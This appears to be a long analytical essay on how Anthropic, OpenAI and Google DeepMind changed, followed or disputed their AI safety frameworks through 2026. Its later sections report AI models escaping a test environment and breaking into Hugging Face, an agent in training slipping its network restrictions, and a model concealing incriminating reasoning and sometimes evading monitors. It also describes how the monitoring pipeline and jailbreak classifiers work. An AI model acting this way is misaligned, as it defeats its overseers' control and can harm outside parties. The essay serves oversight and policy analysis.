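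The reaction was probably muted because Google DeepMind had promised so little. Its 2024 stopping rule was already loose, so it had no clear pledge to withdraw.

It also strengthened the framework. The February 2025 version recommended a level of security for each capability threshold, filling the gap Karnofsky had pointed out in the first version, and included an approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

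In its February 2025 framework, Meta pledged to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. But a model counted as "critical" only if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, so the pledge didn't apply if a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible. This condition worked much like an escape clause, although Meta didn't call it one. The index's finding means that Meta has since retreated from even this limited pledge.

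| Company and date | Change | Direction | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Some safeguards may depend on what other companies do | Weaker | They do little good if only one company has them |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A recommended security level for each threshold | Stronger | It had listed this as future work |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system | Weaker | The competitor would already have raised the risk |
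| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed | Weaker | Other policies can deal with it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | Stronger | Models could change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Rewrite to cover training more fully | Unclear | Models had become dangerous before release |

Williams and Freund worried that other companies might use Anthropic's change in version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That may still happen, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made some of their safeguards conditional on what competitors did about a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic, which had promised the most, was the last of the three to give up on acting alone.

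### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks it did. Anthropic employees had told him that the RSP would keep the company from abandoning its commitments later. Some also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. He argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders wanted to, which the policy didn't say.

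Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended RSPs in 2023, replied that he had only been answering the complaint that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. He agreed that the company could always change the text, and said people should now expect less from RSPs because governments had become very unlikely to turn them into law.

The text of the 2023 policy supports Hubinger on the narrow point. On its second page, the policy committed Anthropic to pausing its scaling or delaying new models whenever its ability to scale outpaced its safeguards, but it also let the board approve changes. Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly, before reaching the higher levels where it expected to fall short, so it withdrew the promise without having violated it.

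But the same text makes it hard to accept Karnofsky's description of what Anthropic gave up as "implied" unilateral commitments. The 2023 sentence does use the word "implies", but to introduce the words "we commit to pause". Anthropic was still calling the policy a public commitment in May 2025, nine months before it dropped the idea, so readers who took it as one weren't misreading it.

Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

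Habryka's general principle is too strong, since nearly every company policy can be changed and some still constrain people in the meantime. A better version is that a promise binds when the person who made it needs someone else's consent to get out of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust came close to filling that role, but the board only had to consult the trust and could then approve the change without its consent. For the test of durability, it makes little difference whether a company breaks a promise or withdraws it first. Either way, the pause commitment will not be in force when Anthropic has a model it can't make safe in time.

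### Was the promise worth keeping?

Habryka called Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that abandoning it was right, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its word, which he thought was much better than quietly editing the policy just before a release. So the critics and the company disagree less about the decision than about what Anthropic owes for having made the promise.

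Karnofsky's main argument against the promise is that it distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. He saw this happening as Anthropic prepared for the standards beyond level 3. The old text does create that incentive, because Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted them and stood to lose from a bad result.

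However, a company's incentive to misjudge its own tests depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. When they were manageable, the old rule led to caution. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its model didn't need them, although it wasn't sure that the model did. Another way to deal with the incentive is to have someone else judge the tests. Version 3.0 removes the penalty for judging honestly, but Anthropic still judges its own tests in all but rare cases. Williams and Freund similarly complain that the company will be grading its own homework.

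Karnofsky also argues that pausing alone wouldn't help. He expects that in today's politics, a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look deluded, and that competitors close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. He thinks a company that is winning is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. Williams and Freund partly disagree. They think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a company that concludes in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction.

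Neither side can point to a leading developer that paused before 2026 for long enough to settle the question. But Anthropic's earlier policy narrows the disagreement. From October 2024, it no longer required the company to pause if a competitor reached a threshold first without proper safeguards. The promise to pause therefore mattered most when Anthropic was ahead, which Mowshowitz thinks it arguably was by early 2026. He points out that under version 3.0, Anthropic is willing to cross a dangerous threshold first. The company does say it will adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead, but it would first have to conclude that it had one.

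Williams and Freund are also a little too generous here. They are less worried than others about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, partly because they never thought it would follow through, and partly because the escape clause had already made every commitment conditional in principle. In giving the second reason, they treat all conditions as alike, but a promise to wait unless a rival has already crossed the line is much stronger than a promise to wait only if rivals wait too.

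Their overall judgement was negative at first but became more positive as they studied the new version. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or openly replaced it with something else. They prefer the last, because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They value the Risk Reports most, particularly for models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They also think the company should now push harder for regulation, since it says the problem is that nobody can act alone.

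Mowshowitz gives the replacements less weight. He writes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent", and that its experiment in governing itself is over. This goes too far. Version 3.0 no longer includes a promise to stop, but it still commits the company to keep its level 3 safeguards and to publish Risk Reports on a schedule, and outsiders could tell if a report didn't appear. Mowshowitz has a stronger case about trust. Before the RSP, people at Anthropic had given others the impression that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI, and it later did. Someone who has seen both that assurance and the promise to stop lapse has good reason to discount new ones.

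He also said that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real loss to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A few days later it was too early to know how long the pause would last or how much Anthropic would lose by it. The pause applies to general release, while the 2023 commitment also covered training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, discusses Anthropic's steps under the heading of voluntary actions, so the company can presumably end the pause voluntarily too.

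## Do companies follow the frameworks they publish?

The public record contains few clear cases of companies breaking their own frameworks. Most of the known cases instead involve reports that came later than promised, arguments about what a rule meant, or claims of compliance that nobody outside the company can check.

### The White House commitments

The most systematic evidence concerns the promises companies made to the White House, rather than their own frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies, including Apple, which signed a year after the first group. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for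 its weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company got a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest category was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for that category as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual company scores it reports.

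A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, so the scores don't show that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies have the strongest case for silence on security, because details of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero also do little model development of their own. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

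The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

Companies left the clearest evidence of keeping a promise where keeping it served their own interests, a pattern that the average score doesn't show. All sixteen had described what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US agency test their models.

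Other broad assessments address the slightly different question of whether companies meet external standards. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index. Despite that title, the index's main finding was that companies fell short of "emerging global standards", largely because the depth and quality of their work were uneven. A company that never agreed to those standards could fall short of them without breaking any of its own commitments.

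### Late and missing safety reports

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally contains those results. It published a short one about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google said the March version was experimental and that it publishes a card when a model becomes generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

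The Seoul text calls for public reporting but sets no deadline for reports on individual models, so this looks more like a late report than a broken rule. Google's explanation is still weak, because members of the public were already using the experimental version and the label did not reduce any danger the model posed.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 and published no safety report for it, saying that it wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need a separate one. The White House commitment, as quoted by Wang and colleagues, covered only models more powerful than the "current" industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was more capable than anything available when OpenAI signed the commitment in July 2023, but OpenAI and its competitors had stronger models by the time GPT-4.1 came out. The commitment therefore required a report only if "current" refers to the day of signing rather than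 the day of release.

The second reading is more natural for a promise meant to last for years, and OpenAI had a fair case that a weaker model adds little danger. But the company decided on its own that the model was exempt. When a report is missing, whether from OpenAI, Google or xAI (which released Grok 4 without one), outsiders can't tell whether the company ran the tests.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

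The most serious allegation of a broken rule concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "high" for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. The safeguards included training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use automatically, and restricting its most advanced abilities to trusted users, according to Fortune (2026). In this respect OpenAI followed its framework.

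OpenAI's framework also provides for safeguards against the model itself going rogue, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Fortune, 2026). Within days, the Midas Project argued that the framework required these safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release. The group alleged that OpenAI had therefore violated California's AI safety law, which makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own published framework or mislead the public about compliance.

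OpenAI disputed this and said it was complying with the law. It had written in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards apply only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods, according to Fortune. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had included this statement to clarify the framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

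OpenAI may well have meant this all along, and the condition makes sense, because a model that can help with hacking but can't work alone for long has less opportunity to go rogue. But OpenAI published the clarification alongside the first model for which it mattered. It's also not obvious that the condition exempts this model, since OpenAI described it as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". OpenAI would have to argue that those tasks fall short of the autonomy it meant in its framework, and under the framework OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

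#### After the Hugging Face break-in

A similar dispute began in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the definition of "critical" for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that rating and, if not, whether it would have the required safeguards ready before it continued development. The Midas Project's founder also thought the model met the definition, read plainly.

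OpenAI later rated a different model, Astra, "critical", but that doesn't establish whether the model involved in the break-in had already reached that level. Even if it had, a violation of the framework would be hard to prove, because OpenAI had never specified what safeguards a "critical" model needs during development.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In autumn 2026 Anthropic faced a harder test than any of these, because it concluded that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its own policy, the one for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress.

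"Dramatic acceleration" means that Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two. If a normal year made models nine times better by some measure of computing power and efficiency, a year at double the pace would make them 81 times better. Anthropic compares the pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The definition also requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

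Anthropic had revised this definition on 8 July, a week before the date on which it assessed its models for its August Risk Report. The revision narrowed the threshold by making clear that a steady pace of progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The change probably didn't determine the outcome, though, because the later evidence suggests that progress had sped up.

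#### What the August report left out

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true overall figure exceeded two.

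Anthropic gave METR the private version and a lot of other internal data. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public version had understated the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

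The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have assumed a wider margin, and they didn't learn that the company considered it plausible that it had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic says in its policy that it intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative". The August report fell short of that on an important point, although it was not a clear breach, because the policy states an intention and 1.97 is below the threshold.

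#### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR also estimated that by October, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear measure of success.

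METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had interviewed staff and seen data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

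Anthropic's reason for the redactions has merit. If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing what makes it faster would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

Outsiders could not easily have worked out the answer either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that they had made one sudden jump and otherwise improved at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment. She read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the threshold had already been crossed.

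#### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it updated its position in successive drafts of its prospectus. In the draft of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

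A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner explains, the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast is sensible, because by the time a trend in test scores proves that research has accelerated, the research has already happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than observations. The prospectus didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, and its forecasts were among the evidence METR couldn't publish.

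Anthropic disclosed the decision in its prospectus, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors, but a misleading safety framework has usually brought only criticism. That legal risk may be why investors learned of the decision first, though METR's review could also have prompted the disclosure.

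#### What the policy required next

Since Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in February, meeting the threshold doesn't oblige it to stop. The current Anthropic policy instead lists what the company plans to do:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
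- test systematically for dangerous tendencies in Claude, partly by studying the model's internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes
- publish Risk Reports on the progress of all this, with a review by at least one independent outsider

The policy gives no dates for the first four. Anthropic had already made substantial progress on the fourth, having reached a related goal for chemical and biological weapons in October. It doesn't appear to have shown publicly that it has finished the other three. In the prospectus, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, so as of early December the company hadn't missed a deadline, but it also hadn't shown that it had done most of what the policy describes.

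One provision could still require Anthropic to hold back development and release of a model. It applies if Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic announced a pause on general releases on 30 November, but its chief executive presented the company's steps as voluntary, so the pause may not have been an application of this provision.

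The policy is also ambiguous about when it requires outside review. Its detailed rules guarantee a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic met the threshold through its expected rate of progress, without saying that any existing model had crossed it. On a strict reading, those rules might not apply yet, although the list above separately includes a promise of an outside review of the company's progress.

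### Why compliance is harder to see

Companies do follow their frameworks, often without attracting attention. In late 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under its Preparedness Framework, found that its cyber abilities were below the "high" threshold, and reported this in a few lines of a safety report. The result doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the model had reached the threshold.

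Anthropic published its August Risk Report on the 14th (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026), within six months of the policy that introduced these reports, as promised. The 186-page report revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than any it had released. It assessed the company's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, the most the policy allows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information that it didn't have to.

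Outside testing is better evidence of compliance than a company's own account, although the terms of the testing vary. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR tested it and had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in its measurements. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked without pay and had ten business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

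Anthropic had even more control over a review of a different part of the August report, on the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would probably never hear of a review it vetoed.

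An earlier review shows that outsiders can get a company to correct itself. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The report had relied heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees to support this claim. In its updated review, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. The later dispute over the factor of two was about this kind of partial acceleration.

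Failures are easier to find when a company has promised to make something public. Anyone who knows when a model came out can see that its safety report is missing. But if a company quietly delays a model for two weeks to fix a safeguard, outsiders see only the release date. Watchdogs also have more reason to publicise a breach than a routine success, and people rightly discount a company's own claim that it has behaved well. A list of known cases therefore can't show how often companies comply.

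Some failures are just as hard to see, so the real record isn't necessarily better than it looks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Those classifiers are among the protections Anthropic had promised to maintain. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its previous assessment of the risk. Outsiders learned of the problem only because the company found and reported it, as its policy requires for noteworthy lapses.

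Employees might know about other failures. Anthropic's policy lets its employees report suspected violations anonymously, and the board gets an update every quarter. If the company confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board. It "may" also notify the public, but it doesn't have to.

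## Have the frameworks changed what companies do?

In at least one case, a framework probably did change what a company does. Anthropic built strong protections against the use of its models for biological and chemical weapons, and Holden Karnofsky, who worked on its framework, says the company wouldn't have got that far without one. Other changes are harder to credit to a framework, either because something else prompted them or because the framework didn't require them.

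### Anthropic's level 3 protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had protected earlier models at level 2, by training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves.

Anthropic kept the level 3 rules for deployment narrow. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are aimed mainly at long, start-to-finish help that adds to what people can do without a language model. A user who gets Claude to give the chemical formula for sarin hasn't defeated them. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, which gets past the restrictions on one question after another and lets an attacker work through a whole project.

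To stop such tricks, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check the conversation:

1. Anthropic generates artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about these weapons, and trains the classifiers to tell them apart.
2. While Claude is running, the classifiers check both what the user writes and what Claude writes, and block the harmful kind.
3. More powerful classifiers look through conversations afterwards for jailbreaks that got past the first ones. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks.
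4. When a new jailbreak turns up, Anthropic generates others like it and uses them to train a better classifier.

The classifiers need extra computing power, and they sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic therefore gives some users access to models without these restrictions.

The security rules involved more than 100 controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. A less common one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, for example, a thief copying out a gigabyte per second would need about half an hour. At ten megabytes per second, the theft would take more than two days, giving security staff much longer to notice.

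#### Would Anthropic have done this anyway?

Karnofsky was working on the policy at Anthropic when the company switched these protections on. He wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic wouldn't have made Claude as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without "something very much like the RSP". Researchers had prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

He puts more weight on coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions got blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Claude applied the same rules. These people had different managers and other priorities. Because of the policy, they all knew the company had publicly committed to the goal and its leaders supported it. He thinks that without the policy, only some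 teams would have cared and the protection would have been weak.

This is believable because it is specific and because large organisations often fail in this way. The timing also fits, since according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need the new standard. The policy also seems to have had an effect after the release. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard, and Karnofsky says colleagues who want to change the classifiers are often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

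He is less sure that the work was worth all the effort. The eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 also means the protection was less complete than the company had believed. Anthropic says it put the level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Putting them in place is good evidence of changed behaviour, but only a mild test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy if that required a great sacrifice.

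### Mixed effects on security, and worse ones at level 4

Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to build up its security faster, and that this was good. But the company concentrated on protecting its model weights, especially on limiting outgoing data, and he worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about whether level 3 security had to stop a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time available, and believes Anthropic probably met the standard without that requirement, even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, those limits, the company's most distinctive security measure, went beyond what the final wording required, and the policy's effect came from the general push to take security seriously.

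Karnofsky is critical of level 4. Anthropic had barely defined it, but people understood it to include protection against state-backed hackers, which he thought would require a long pause. The urgency that had driven the level 3 work disappeared. Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. Karnofsky also felt pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

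He concludes that a framework works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. This is also the main argument for version 3.0 of the policy, which he led, so both his praise and his criticism of the old policy support his own redesign. He may still be right, but his criticism isn't the admission against interest it might appear to be.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI first warned about Astra, a different model, on 7 August, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out a "critical" rating for cyberattacks.

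Astra reached the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack, and had concluded that the model met the definition. OpenAI also paused some of its training, for more than one reason. Press accounts differed on both the threshold and the pause.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the break-in | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | The break-in |
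| Following the break-in | Stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | The break-in |
| From 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules, and monitored all of Astra's use of tools | Astra's possible "critical" rating |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements, prompted by both |
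| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and testing its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet |

On 18 August OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. In its September account, it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the framework works, because a company whose models had just attacked an outsider would have had good reason to stop and repair its defences even without a framework.

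The measures of 7 August are better evidence that the framework changed what OpenAI did. The framework requires safeguards for a "critical" model even if only staff use it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason for the internal controls. They included encrypting saved copies of the model and testing its behaviour before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also announced its conclusion the day after reaching it, in terms that outsiders could compare with a definition it had published in 2025. It might have kept the result to itself if it had never defined a "critical" level.

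OpenAI did less than a literal reading of its framework suggests. The framework says that once a model is "critical", the company will "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards for that level. But OpenAI continued some work on Astra throughout August under stricter controls. It could argue that it hadn't yet confirmed the rating, or that the new controls were the standard it had to specify.

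#### What the new monitoring does

OpenAI's new monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

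OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because the estimate doesn't apply to the rest of OpenAI's computing.

OpenAI's monitoring has already led to one pause. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It has since built a control system that can cut off a research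 model's output within 35 seconds.

This monitoring has limits. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the model that escaped in July wasn't being monitored at all because the company had underestimated it. A framework that scales safeguards to a model's abilities offers little protection when the company underestimates those abilities.

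#### How much did the rating delay Astra?

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The company released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI hasn't given the original release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

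OpenAI also worked on Astra's safeguards during those weeks. When it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. But OpenAI itself decided that these safeguards were good enough. Accounts also differ on who at OpenAI does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

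The framework probably made OpenAI's response to Astra faster, more public and somewhat stricter. The break-in seems to have influenced the rest of the response more than the framework did.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a sharp increase in its hacking ability. It instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This was the most striking restriction on a release in this period, but it was probably not triggered by a framework threshold.

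Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required this. The company had removed cyberattacks from the policy two months earlier, so it set no hacking threshold for Mythos Preview. The danger was more than a marketing claim. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

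Anthropic gave up some revenue by limiting who could use its new model. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So a company can give up revenue for safety without a rule requiring it. This slightly weakens the case that Anthropic would not have built the level 3 protections without its policy.

A few executives can decide in an afternoon to withhold a model, but making a model resist jailbreaks takes many teams many months. Karnofsky claims that the policy kept those teams working towards the same goal. The earlier work on classifiers may also have made it easier to release the later model safely, but that is a guess.

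According to gentic.news, Anthropic again did more than its framework required with Claude Mythos 5. The company concluded that the model didn't meet its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but applied the protections meant for that threshold anyway. The framework may still have helped by describing those protections in advance.

### How companies respond to outside findings

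Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for changes in companies' behaviour without relying on the companies' own accounts of their motives. Their November 2026 study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports on AI models published by government institutes, academics and independent testers between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and identified 211 that reflected badly on a particular model or developer and might count as a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

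Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found such responses to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of all 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

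The true response rate is almost certainly higher than 14%. Companies have little reason to announce that an outsider found a weakness in their defences, and the study counts an unannounced fix as no response. If companies had dealt with half of the other 154 findings without announcing it, the rate would be 57%. The researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently.

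Even so, the result is evidence against a strong claim that the frameworks have changed what companies do. Companies had said they would take these kinds of hazards seriously, but outsiders usually couldn't confirm that anybody had acted. This is partly because the frameworks rarely require a company to respond to outside testers. The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding and following up, modelled on those in industries such as medicines and transport.

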